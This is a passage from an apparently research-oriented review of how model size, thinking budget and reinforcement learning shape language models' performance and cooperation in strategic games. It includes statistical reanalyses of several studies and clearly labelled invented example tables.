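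A comparison of model sizes would also have to train the models on games. In Tan and colleagues' tests, mathematics training improved performance on other mathematics problems but hardly at all on programming or science, and it made the larger models worse at logic puzzles. The trend with size they found for mathematics may therefore be quite different from the trend for auctions or card games.

Fully open families allow a third approach, which is to find out when a difference between sizes appears. OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, comes in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and the institute has published training data and intermediate checkpoints along with the finished models. A researcher could have checkpoints from each stage play the same generated games. The results might look like these invented ones:

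| Checkpoint | 7B | 32B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 22 | 31 | 9 |
| After instruction tuning | 35 | 46 | 11 |
| After reinforcement learning | 48 | 70 | 22 |

Half of the 22-point gap between the finished models appears during reinforcement learning, so testing only those models could overstate the effect of size. If the training records show that the 7-billion model had 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning and the 32-billion model had 2,000, the researcher could test the larger model's checkpoint from step 1,000. If that checkpoint scored 60, the gap at equal training would be 12 points, and the larger model's additional steps would account for the other 10.

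Comparing two model sizes can show a difference but not a trend, because any two points lie on a straight line. Outsiders can't make even this comparison with closed models, since they can't see the checkpoints and often don't know the parameter counts. They can often change how long a closed model reasons before it answers, and that comparison has the advantage of keeping the weights the same.

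## Testing what longer reasoning adds to the same model

If a researcher runs the same weights with a small and a large thinking budget, then size, training data and post-training can't explain a difference in the scores. Both runs should also use the same games, deals and opponents.

Luck can easily hide the effect of reasoning, so it matters that the model plays the same deals at both reasoning settings. Suppose its results vary from deal to deal with a standard deviation of 4 chips at each setting. If it plays separate deals at each setting, the difference between two results has a standard deviation of 5.7 chips. If it plays the same deals and the results have a correlation of 0.8, this falls to 2.5 chips, and the researcher needs a fifth as many deals for an equally precise estimate.

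### What each method really varies

Researchers have several ways to make a model spend more computation on a move, and most of them change something besides the length of its reasoning:

| Method | What the researcher sets | What else can happen |
|---|---|---|
| Effort setting | A level such as low or high | The length may hardly change |
| Hard token cap | The most tokens a model may write | Some answers stop before the move |
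| Forced continuation | Extra words when the model would stop | The model reasons past its usual stopping point |
| Repeated sampling | The number of separate answers | The vote changes how random the moves are |
| Step-by-step prompt | The instructions | The model takes a different approach |

Raising a model's reasoning-effort setting doesn't always make it write more, so researchers need to record the number of tokens as well as the setting. Otherwise, an unchanged score could mean either that extra reasoning didn't help or that the model did no extra reasoning. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) tested two models on arithmetic and found that they wrote almost the same number of tokens at low and high effort. The paper suggests that the setting mostly limits how much a model may write, while training determines how much it does write. By contrast, in a tic-tac-toe experiment in *Towards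 Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), GPT-5 nano wrote about 1,055 tokens per move at low effort and 7,248 at high effort.

A hard token cap has no effect on moves where the model would have stopped before reaching it. On other moves, it can cut the model off before it has chosen a move, as Pechon-Elkins and Chun's 1,024-token limit did.

Researchers can control the length of reasoning more directly by forcing a model to continue. *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) added a word such as "So" or "Hmm" to the end of a model's output and let the model continue from there. On AIME 2024, this did slightly worse than the ordinary method at some intermediate token budgets, but better at budgets above 6,144 tokens. Because the model would normally have stopped earlier, the result may not apply to ordinary use.

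Repeated sampling uses more computation without making any single line of reasoning longer. Georgousis and colleagues had some players choose by majority vote, using three answers in the prisoner's dilemma and five in rock-paper-scissors. Voting can distort a good random strategy. In their version of rock-paper-scissors with a tripled payoff, the equilibrium is to play scissors 60% of the time and rock and paper 20% each. If a model's individual answers followed that mix exactly, a five-answer vote would make it play scissors about 77% of the time.

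In *LLM CHESS* (2025), three or five copies of o4-mini proposed chess moves at low reasoning effort, and another copy chose among them at medium effort. The extra proposals brought no significant improvement over 30 or more games, although higher reasoning effort did help. The best way to use a reasoning budget can differ between tasks, and *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) found that simply extending it may not be the best choice on hard general benchmarks.

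Step-by-step prompts have the least predictable effects. Jia and colleagues compared the fitted strategic depth of 13 models with and without one. With the standard payoffs, depth rose for seven models in the competitive game, seven in the cooperation game and four in the mixed-motive game. GPT-4o had the sharpest decline in the competitive game, from 1.54 to 0.51. It began by wrongly assuming that its opponent wanted to minimise its payoff, and it based the extra reasoning on that assumption.

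Claude 3 Opus had the largest increase in depth in the same game, from 1.13 to 4.26, after catching a calculation error partway through. The starting figure is close to meaningless, though, because the fitted precision, which measures how strongly choices follow payoffs, was 0.000 without the prompt. At zero precision the formula predicts random choices at every depth, so a depth of 1.13 fits the data no better than any other.

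### GENSTRAT's paired experiment

Shadarevian and colleagues come closest to the ideal comparison. They ran four models at low and high effort on their generated card games, against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B. Each of the 260 pairs consists of one model's low-effort and high-effort results on the same deal against the same opponent. In the table, a gain is the average number of chips by which high effort improved a model's margin over its opponent. The last column estimates, from the width of each interval, how large a true gain would have to be for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it:

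| Model | Gain | 95% interval | Pairs | Detectable gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.37 | −0.31 to +1.21 | 104 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.06 | −1.83 to +2.00 | 32 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.53 | +0.40 to +0.60 | 30 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.19 | 0.00 to +0.36 | 94 | 0.26 |

Only the gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro is statistically significant, and it comes from just three games. Its narrow interval is misleading. The researchers calculated it by repeatedly drawing three games at random, with repeats allowed, and averaging their gains. The game with the lowest gain has a 1 in 27 chance (3.7%) of being drawn all three times, and so does the game with the highest. A 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% at each end, so this one runs from the lowest game's average gain to the highest.

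If each game had ten pairs, gains of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.6 would reproduce both the published average and the published interval. A standard interval that allows for having only three values would run from about 0.25 to 0.82. That is still above zero, but three games are limited evidence about card games in general.

The other three results can't rule out a benefit from longer reasoning. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 really gained 0.37 chips, an experiment of this size would detect the gain only about 16% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take roughly 900 pairs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the data are compatible with anything from a large loss to a large gain.

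Together, the four results favour a modest benefit from more reasoning effort. All four are positive, which would happen one time in 16 if effort had no effect and the results were independent. The average gain, weighted by the number of pairs, is +0.29, with a rough interval of −0.1 to +0.7.

Even a modest benefit from longer reasoning can affect a ranking. GPT-5.4's estimated gain of 0.19 chips is the same size as its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main tournament. In that tournament, GPT-5.4 ran at high effort and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort, while the listed identifiers of the Gemini models don't specify a level. Small differences between these models' results could therefore come partly from their effort settings.

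A larger experiment should add games before it adds more deals of the same games. Suppose the true gain has a standard deviation of 0.5 chips across games, and results have a standard deviation of 2 chips across pairs within a game. The average gain over 300 pairs then has a standard error of 0.31 chips if the pairs come from three games, and 0.15 if they come from 30.

### Several effort levels, and a case where more effort hurt

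Testing only two levels can't show where the benefit of longer reasoning runs out. The tic-tac-toe experiment used three, against an opponent that always played optimally:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 nano, optimal moves** | 73.1% | 84.3% | 88.0% |
| **GPT-5 nano, tokens per move** | 1,055 | 3,527 | 7,248 |
| **GPT-5 mini, optimal moves** | 75.8% | 88.7% | 92.2% |
| **GPT-5 mini, tokens per move** | 351 | 763 | 1,899 |

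Raising reasoning effort from low to medium added 11 to 13 percentage points. Raising it from medium to high added less than 4, although it at least doubled the number of tokens, and the intervals for medium and high overlap. More tokens did not mean better play across the two models, since GPT-5 nano at low effort used more tokens than GPT-5 mini at medium effort but chose optimal moves much less often.

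Longer reasoning also improved play in chess. In *LLM CHESS*, four models improved by up to 15% from low to medium reasoning effort and by up to 20% from low to high. But their opponent moved at random, so they could not predict its choices, and tic-tac-toe against a perfect player doesn't require guessing what the opponent believes. Both experiments mostly test whether a model can work out the consequences of moves on a visible board.

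*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) compared GPT-OSS-120B at medium and high reasoning effort and reconstructed the lines of play the model considered. At high effort, the model explored more lines and won more often. The paper concludes that the additional search caused the improvement. That is plausible, but the experiment directly varied only the effort setting, and the model may also have checked the position more carefully or made fewer slips.

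In *Lies We Can See* (2026), models play a deception game in which an imposter tries to kill the other players without being caught, while they try to finish a set of missions. Raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort cut its win rate as the imposter from 58% to 21% (5 wins in 24 matches). At high effort, it kept planning to delay attacks until there were no witnesses, which gave the other players time to make progress on their missions.

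This result is exploratory and covers one model in one role. With only 24 matches, the 95% interval for the lower rate is wide, at about 9% to 40%, but still well below 58%. The result also shows that longer reasoning can change a model's disposition, in this case its caution, as well as the quality of its calculations. A researcher who looked only at the win rate could easily mistake excessive caution for an inability to plan.

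Longer reasoning may also help less when the hard part is understanding other people. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that more reasoning effort made no significant difference on two tests of reasoning about what others believe and intend, and that slow thinking could reduce accuracy on more complex questions of this kind. The tests used questions with fixed answers rather than games, so the results are only indirect evidence about strategic play.

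A study needs much narrower intervals than GENSTRAT's to show convincingly that extra reasoning effort has little effect. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tested a model at three levels of effort on the same 1,200 one-player problems about when to stop. The difference between low and medium effort was −0.004, with an interval of −0.017 to 0.008, and the difference between medium and high was similarly small. This is good evidence that higher effort added little on this task.

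The same study also found that the share of answers arriving within 10 seconds fell from 99.8% at low effort to 91.1% at high effort. In a game with a 10-second limit, almost 9% of high-effort moves would have come too late, so the score could fall even if the extra reasoning improved the moves.

### Turning thinking on and off

Some studies compare a model with thinking on and off instead of varying how much it thinks. Affonso found almost no effect on cooperation. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its thinking version 26.5%, while the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3% and 39.8% of the time. No model had more than 616 trials, so the margin of error on each difference is at least about 5 points.

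These results suggest that thinking did not drive the large differences in cooperation between models, but they leave open whether it improved strategic reasoning.

Georgousis and colleagues found that changing the model mattered more than turning thinking on or off. In their 16-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude 3.7 cooperated with its copies in every round and scored 64 points, with or without thinking. Claude 4 scored less than 50 in both settings and defected much more, particularly with thinking on. The researchers suggest that deeper reasoning may hinder cooperation. The comparison only weakly supports that explanation, because Claude 4 was also trained differently and thinking made no difference to Claude 3.7.

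Their rock-paper-scissors results show how much the effect of thinking can vary between versions of one game. The table gives the change in average points when thinking was on, against the program that plays a fixed cycle:

| Version of the game | Claude 3.7 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +6.0 | +1.0 |
| Reversed rules | +14.6 | −4.6 |
| Reversed rules, step-by-step prompt | −9.6 | −3.0 |
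| Rock against paper counts triple | −7.0 | −3.8 |

Scores were lower with thinking turned on in five of the eight comparisons. Each average comes from only five matches, so individual changes could easily be due to chance. A step-by-step prompt may also explain part of the variation. In the two rows for reversed rules, it had already helped both models play well without thinking, which left less room for thinking to improve their scores.

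Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, provide a more informative pair. They had Claude 3.7 play the beauty contest, with and without thinking, against opponents that the prompt described in different ways. They estimated the depth of its reasoning for each:

| Opponent | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| A language model | 3.8 | 4.1 |
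| An expert | 6.0 | 7.9 |

With thinking on, Claude reasoned slightly less deeply against a human and more deeply against an expert. Shallower reasoning can be an advantage against ordinary people, so the average change in depth would miss what may be the main benefit of thinking, adjusting better to the opponent. To test this, a researcher could have Claude play actual groups of people with thinking on and with it off, and count how often it wins in each setting.

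### Why longer answers can go with worse play

A study that never changes the thinking budget can still record how much each model writes, and it is tempting to compare those counts with the scores. Jia and colleagues did this for three of their strongest models and found that longer reasoning did not go with greater depth. Their figures for games with the standard payoffs are:

| Game | o1 | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
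|---|---|---|---|
| **Competitive, tokens** | 7,747 | 8,938 | 10,980 |
| **Competitive, depth** | 4.74 | 1.31 | 0.08 |
| **Cooperation, tokens** | 3,198 | 5,967 | 1,765 |
| **Cooperation, depth** | 2.80 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| **Mixed-motive, tokens** | 3,473 | 5,944 | 2,318 |
| **Mixed-motive, depth** | 0.14 | 3.35 | 2.72 |

In the competitive game, the models that wrote more had less depth, but in the mixed-motive game, o3-mini wrote the most and had the greatest depth. Across all nine combinations, the correlation between length and depth is about −0.29, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few points.

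Even a strong negative correlation wouldn't show that longer reasoning hurts. Models may write more when a game is harder. All three wrote the most in the competitive game, and the payoff table that Jia and colleagues print for it has three actions per player, compared with two in the other games. Models may also write more when they are unsure. Jia and colleagues noticed that R1 repeatedly expressed self-doubt in competitive games without reaching better answers. If uncertainty causes both long answers and mistakes, shortening the answers won't prevent the mistakes.

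In an invented example, a model plays 100 easy games and 100 hard ones. Longer reasoning improves its chances in both:

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of success, easy games** | 90% | 95% |
| **Chance of success, hard games** | 30% | 50% |

When the model sets its own reasoning length, it reasons briefly in 80 easy games and 20 hard ones, and at length in 20 easy games and 80 hard ones. With brief reasoning it succeeds in 72 easy games and 6 hard ones, or 78 out of 100. With long reasoning it succeeds in 19 easy games and 40 hard ones, or 59 out of 100, so long reasoning appears to lower the success rate by 19 points. If the researcher instead sets the reasoning length, the model succeeds in 60% of games when it always reasons briefly and 72.5% when it always reasons at length. Longer reasoning therefore raises the success rate by 12.5 points, but the correlation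 is negative because the model reasons at length mostly in hard games.

Comparing answers within a single game would fix the problem in this example, but not the problem of uncertainty, because a model may be more confused on one attempt than on another. Assigning the reasoning budget at random addresses both problems.

Harder problems don't always lead to longer answers. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gave three reasoning models puzzles of increasing difficulty. The models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, up to a point, and then wrote less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. A short answer could therefore mean that a puzzle was easy or that it was far too hard, so controlling for answer length is a poor way to adjust for difficulty.

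Some tokens also have no effect on the choice. In beauty contests where the models explained their steps, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli found that Claude 3.7 with thinking kept reasoning after first reaching its final answer in 37% of runs, o3 in 21% and DeepSeek R1 in 1.4%. Across their three games, the number of tokens did not predict how accurately models responded to an opponent of known reasoning depth.

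The content of a model's reasoning may be more informative than its length. Shadarevian and colleagues had another language model rate the reasoning behind 9,778 moves on scales from 0 to 3. Each extra point for planning predicted 0.93 more chips in the games where later events mattered most than it did in other games. For reasoning about private cards, the figure was 1.15 chips in the games where that information mattered most. Reasoning about the opponent showed no such benefit. The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations. A model may discuss its hand in detail because the hand already decides the game.

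### Why switching thinking off does not undo reasoning training

A reasoning model with thinking turned off has the same weights as with it on, including the effects of its reasoning training, so it is a poor stand-in for a model that never had that training. Some models are also trained specifically for the "off" setting, which in the larger Qwen3 models happened after the reasoning training.

A model can still reason in its visible answer when thinking is turned off. When Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli asked Claude 3.7 to explain its choice in the beauty contest, it went through an average of 5.6 steps with thinking off and 4.2 with thinking on.

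These invented scores show what the switch can miss:

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Before reasoning training** | 40 | 42 |
| **After reasoning training** | 50 | 60 |

Switching thinking off in the trained model lowers its score from 60 to 50, so longer reasoning adds 10 points with those weights. The score stays above the untrained model's 40 because training adds another 10 points even when the model answers briefly. A researcher who took 50 to be the untrained model's score would miss that gain. It would also be a mistake to assume that an untrained model would gain 10 points by writing more, since the top row shows that longer reasoning adds only 2 points before training.

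A step-by-step prompt doesn't reliably turn an ordinary model into a reasoning model. DeepSeek developed V3 and R1 from the same pretrained model, but only R1 had extensive reasoning training. Jia and colleagues' estimates of depth allow a rough comparison:

| Game | V3 | V3 with prompt | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 0.18 | 3.27 | 3.55 |
| Mixed-motive | 1.40 | 2.82 | 2.72 |
| Uncertain payoffs, equal odds | 1.30 | 0.91 | 4.23 |
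| Signalling | 3.41 | 0.08 | 3.08 |

Prompting V3 to reason step by step brought it close to R1 in the first two games but moved it further away in the other two. Fitted precision was zero for many models in this study, so the exact depths are unreliable, but the pattern does not support the idea that the prompt reproduces R1. To measure what the training added, a researcher needs to test the weights from before and after it, each with both short and long reasoning.

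## Separating reinforcement learning from size and reasoning length

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's strategy score in several ways at once. It tends to make the model reason for longer, makes the extra tokens more useful, and can change dispositions such as willingness to cooperate. Larger models also tend to get more of it, because developers often concentrate it on their strongest models, as Alibaba did with the two largest Qwen3 models.

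A developer who only wants to spend compute efficiently may increase reinforcement learning and model size together. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that, for agents learning tasks without other players, the best model size grows with training compute along a power law. If language models follow a similar rule, a developer with a larger budget for reinforcement learning also has a reason to build a larger model.

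### How Jia and colleagues estimate depth

Two pairs of models in Jia and colleagues' study come close to separating these causes. The 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 share a developer and a generation but differ about 50-fold in size. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model, so they are the same size but differ in reasoning training.

The researchers did not choose their 22 models to vary one thing at a time. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory* (2025), explains that they wanted to see whether larger models, or models that did well on other benchmarks, also reasoned better about strategy. It also concedes that the separate roles of scale and post-training remain unclear.

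Each model played each of 13 games 30 times. In most games, the prompt told it to maximise its payoff and reply only with the number of a row or column. To turn the choices into a depth, the researchers assumed that each one comes from a player whose level k follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ:

P(k) = τ^k · e^(−τ) / k!

A level-0 player chooses at random. A player at level k expects opponents from all the lower levels and responds with precision γ·k, so higher-level players also make fewer mistakes. The researchers found the values of τ and γ that made the language model's choices most likely, and reported τ as its depth of reasoning.

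In some games, τ measures a model's consistency and only weakly reflects how far ahead it reasons. Defecting dominates in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, so if precision is high, only level-0 players cooperate, and the predicted defection rate is 1 − e^(−τ)/2. A model that cooperated in 5 of 30 trials would get a τ of about 1.1, and one that cooperated once would get about 2.7. Training that only made a model less willing to cooperate would therefore raise its τ.

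### Two pairs of models

The estimated depths for the two pairs are:

| Game | Llama 8B | Llama 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 1.298 | 0.988 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Competitive, high stakes | 0.964 | 0.910 | 0.390 | 1.198 |
| Competitive, low stakes | 1.548 | 0.177 | 0.042 | 0.233 |
| Cooperation | 1.066 | 0.379 | 0.183 | 3.550 |
| Cooperation, high payoff | 0.717 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 4.226 |
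| Cooperation, unequal payoffs | 0.000 | 1.118 | 1.118 | 3.944 |
| Mixed-motive | 1.431 | 1.368 | 1.399 | 2.718 |
| Mixed-motive, high punishment | 0.173 | 0.290 | 0.173 | 1.322 |
| Mixed-motive, low punishment | 1.475 | 1.180 | 1.346 | 2.929 |
| Sequential | 0.357 | 0.688 | 0.883 | 0.516 |
| Uncertain payoffs, equal odds | 0.340 | 1.658 | 1.295 | 4.225 |
| Uncertain payoffs, 90% odds | 0.069 | 0.226 | 1.347 | 4.225 |
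| Signalling | 2.336 | 1.543 | 3.410 | 3.079 |

The smaller Llama has the greater depth in 8 of the 13 games. If size made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen about 58% of the time (two-sided sign test), so the count is not good evidence that either model tends to have greater depth. But 13 games are also too few to detect a difference reliably. Even if the larger model had the greater depth in 70% of such games, the test would give a significant result only about 20% of the time.

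Some of the smaller model's apparent wins don't count, because its fitted precision is zero in four of the eight games, which makes the depth meaningless. In the standard competitive game, the formula fits the 8-billion-parameter model's choices no better than random guessing does. It fits the 405-billion-parameter model's choices clearly better, yet the smaller model gets the greater depth.

R1 has greater depth than V3 in 10 of the 13 games. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 9% of the time. But the games aren't independent, because nine of them are variations on three. Counting each type of game once, R1 leads in four types and V3 in two, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 69% of the time by chance. The smaller Llama also leads the larger one in four of the six types.

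o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 also have a value of 4.225 in both games with uncertain payoffs, so it looks like a ceiling, which would hide any difference between the best models. But o1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3 Opus all have a fitted precision of zero in the version with 90% odds. Every depth fits equally well at zero precision, so 4.225 may just be where the fitting software stopped.

The rows for V3 and R1 also appear to be swapped somewhere. In the three cooperation games, R1 has the same depths as o3-mini to three decimal places, which suggests that the two models made the same choices. But in the tables for precision and quality of fit, V3 matches o3-mini, and R1's choices look random. If the mistake is in the table of depths, the ten wins belong to V3.

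Other evidence slightly favours the printed depths. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), both models played 100 single-round prisoner's dilemmas. R1 defected in all 100, which is hard to reconcile with random choices in Jia and colleagues' version, but V3 defected in 97. It would be worth asking for the original choices before relying on this comparison.

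R1 and V3 each have 671 billion parameters and use 37 billion of them for each token, so if the depths are right, parameter count can't explain R1's advantage. Reasoning length still can, because V3 answered with a bare number, while R1 wrote thousands of tokens before answering. Jia and colleagues also call R1 a top model "despite not being the largest", but this is true only for active parameters. R1 and V3 have more total parameters than any other model in the study whose size is public.

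### V3 and R1 against simple opponents

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) also compares V3 and R1. Both models had to think and give a reason before choosing. R1 could still write more, but the difference in reasoning length was probably smaller than in Jia and colleagues' study.

They used a version of rock-paper-scissors with an extra reward for winning with rock, and had the models play 50-round matches against two programs. After a win, the first program usually repeated its move. After a loss, it usually switched to the move that beats its last one. The second program usually repeated a losing move, and after a win it switched to the move that its last one beats. Both followed their rules 80% of the time after a win or a loss. The table gives each model's average lead over the program in points:

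| Opponent | V3 | R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First program | −8.67 | +15.33 | +24.00 |
| Second program | −15.33 | −52.67 | −37.33 |

R1 improved against the first program but declined against the second, so whether reasoning training appears to have helped depends on which program is used. Each average comes from three matches. If both players chose at random, the difference between two such averages would have a standard error of about 13 points, so luck could explain the improvement more easily than the decline.

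R1 lost to the second program, although a player who chose at random would roughly break even against an opponent that used its three moves about equally often. R1's moves must therefore have been predictable in a way that the program's rule could beat. Zheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do well when a game has a clear analytical solution but struggle when they must infer an opponent's strategy.

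### Reasoning models contribute less to the group

Several studies have found that reasoning models free-ride, meaning that they benefit from other players' contributions without contributing themselves. In Li and Shirado's main game, four players each decide whether to contribute to a group project, which doubles the contributions and divides the proceeds equally. Each point contributed returns only half a point to the contributor, so keeping everything is the equilibrium choice. These are the numbers of contributions in 100 single-round games:

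| Ordinary model | Contributions | Reasoning model | Contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7, thinking off | 99 | Claude 3.7, thinking on | 93 |

If the score were closeness to equilibrium, o1 would beat GPT-4o by 76 points, although the two may differ only in disposition.

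Only the Claude comparison keeps the weights the same, and it shows by far the smallest change. Claude contributes with thinking off, which shows that a model trained to reason can still be cooperative. The other three comparisons change the training as well as the reasoning length. V3's cooperation also starts low, which leaves little room for a further fall.

A separate experiment with GPT-4o suggests that reasoning can reduce cooperation without any new training. The model's contributions fell from 96% to 33% when researchers had it work through 15 steps before deciding. But GPT-4o had written those steps itself, and one published example ends with a step to "ensure self-interest". The fall could therefore come from the content of the steps as well as their number.

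Free-riding also makes average payoff a misleading score. In ten-round games, Li and Shirado found that o1 earned more than GPT-4o when they played in the same group, but all-o1 groups earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, varied reasoning effort directly. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, starting each round with 20 tokens (here, units of game money). They could also join a group whose members paid to reward or punish one another. The prompts did not tell the models what to aim for. The four ordinary models never contributed 5 tokens or less, but the reasoning models varied widely:

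| | o1-mini | o3-mini, low effort | o3-mini, medium | o3-mini, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average contribution** | 5.4 | 9.3 | 11.1 | 12.6 |
| **Share contributing 5 or less** | 69% | 7% | 0% | 30% |

With the model's weights fixed, average contributions rose with reasoning effort, whereas one would expect them to fall if longer reasoning caused free-riding. At high effort, 66% of o3-mini's contributions were at least 15 tokens, but 30% were at most 5. These high-effort figures come from a single run, and they are better evidence that effort has an irregular effect than that it promotes cooperation.

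The study can't isolate what caused the difference between ordinary and reasoning models. The reasoning models all came from OpenAI, while the ordinary ones came from three developers, and no reasoning model was known to share a base model with an ordinary one. Reinforcement learning is a plausible cause, but size, other training and the developer's choices about the model's disposition could all contribute.

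### Which stage of training changed the behaviour

Researchers can narrow down the cause by testing saved models from successive stages of training. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) did this for seven families of open models with at most 8 billion parameters. Each family included a pretrained model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a final version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played seven kinds of social dilemma for 200 rounds, and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

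The table gives averages across the families. The first row comes from a game in which players pay to benefit the others, at its most favourable payoffs and with forty rounds visible. The second gives the change in cooperation across six games when the visible history grew from two rounds to forty:

| | Pretrained | Fine-tuned on examples | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation in the donation game** | 54.3% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
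| **Change with longer history, in points** | −1.2 | −8.1 | −10.9 |

The final models' decline exceeds that of the pretrained models by 9.8 points. Fine-tuning on examples, which came before the last training stage, accounts for 6.9 of those points, and the remaining 2.8 could be due to chance. A researcher who compared only the first and last versions might credit reinforcement learning with a change that came mostly from fine-tuning. Some of the final versions learned from pairs of better and worse answers, which is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

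The pretrained models' 54% cooperation rate is close to the 50% expected from random choice, and these models cooperated about as often when the benefit to others was much smaller. Part of the apparent loss of cooperation in that game may therefore come from models starting to take the prompt into account. This can't be the whole explanation, because the pretrained models cooperated far more than half the time in some other games.

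Different stages of reinforcement learning can also push in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues tested seven stages for one model family. A stage that rewarded instruction following made the model more cooperative in one-shot games and in games with either length of history, even though it came after training on human preferences. Knowing only that a model received more reinforcement learning is therefore not enough to predict even the direction in which its disposition will change.

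*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the effects of training and model size statistically. It compares pretrained, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions on tests of whether a model can track someone's false belief, and estimates the differences at the average model size. The instruction-tuned and reasoning versions both did better than the pretrained ones, with coefficients of 0.33 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.57) and 0.74 (0.10 to 1.39) respectively. The intervals overlap heavily, and each coefficient covers all the training after pretraining, so the results don't show how much the reasoning stage added.

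### What more reinforcement learning buys

The largest controlled study of reinforcement learning compute covers mathematics, not games. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of processor time, mostly to vary the training method on an 8-billion-parameter model. They tested each version on 1,000 problems held out from training, and found that the success rate R follows an S-shaped curve as compute C increases:

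R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one run of 100,000 hours, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the rest.

Some training methods have higher performance ceilings than others. For example, using a more precise number format in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Two developers could therefore train the same model with the same amount of compute and get clearly different results because of an unreported technical detail.

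The better method can also depend on when training stops. Suppose two methods both start at 30% and have B = 1. The first has a ceiling of 55% and reaches its halfway point after 2,000 hours. The second has a ceiling of 65% but needs 8,000 hours to get halfway. Their success rates would be:

| Hours of training | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 42.5% | 37.0% |
| 32,000 | 53.5% | 58.0% |
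| 320,000 | 54.8% | 64.1% |

For the second method, the final tenfold increase adds only about 6 points because the model is already near its ceiling. The simple equation given at the start assumes a constant gain for every tenfold increase, so it describes this curve poorly.

Khatri and colleagues also found a higher ceiling with a larger model, Llama 4 Scout. Scout is a mixture-of-experts model and the smaller one is dense, so they differ in design as well as size. Tan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison within Qwen 2.5. Larger models usually did better with equal compute for reinforcement learning, although the 32-billion-parameter model led the 72-billion one early on. Whether compute is equal depends on what the researcher counts. Wilhelm includes the compute used to judge the model's attempts, because a judge that checks each step of a solution gives more useful feedback but also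 uses compute.

Developers disclose too little to place their models on such a curve. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 processor hours for reinforcement learning on R1-Zero, a sibling of R1, equal to 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and that xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

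A ratio is of limited use without a starting point. If reinforcement learning for o1 took 0.5% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase would bring it to 5%, but if it took 5%, the same increase would bring it to 50%. We could not tell from either figure how close the model was to its ceiling, or whether any of the training involved games.

### Adding ability or drawing it out

Reinforcement learning might teach a model something new, or it might make the model more likely to use what it already knows. One test is to give the model as it was before this training many attempts at each problem. Suppose it solves a problem 2% of the time, and training raises this to 60%. The earlier model would have a 98% chance of solving the problem at least once in 200 attempts, so the training mostly made an existing solution more reliable. If the earlier model never succeeded in thousands of attempts,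 new ability would be a better explanation.

This test doesn't work for small games. With two actions, a player who guesses has a 99.9% chance of picking the right one at least once in ten attempts. The test needs games in which guessing almost never succeeds. Someone guessing through 20 decisions with three options each would get them all right about once in 3.5 billion attempts. Researchers could also ask for a written derivation and count only the attempts in which it is correct.

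Some evidence suggests that models have useful information they don't act on. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained simple statistical predictors on the internal activity of open models during three types of game. In four of five tasks, these predictors estimated hidden facts, such as an opponent's card, more accurately than the models did when asked. Choosing the best action based on the predictors' estimates would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games.

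Sobotka and colleagues found a similar pattern in pretrained versions of the models. Reinforcement learning could therefore raise strategy scores by teaching a model to act on information it already has, but the researchers didn't test models before and after such training. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning. This fits that explanation, but more pretraining could also help a model learn new things.

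### Matching models on compute

The cost of an answer depends on both size and reasoning length. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so

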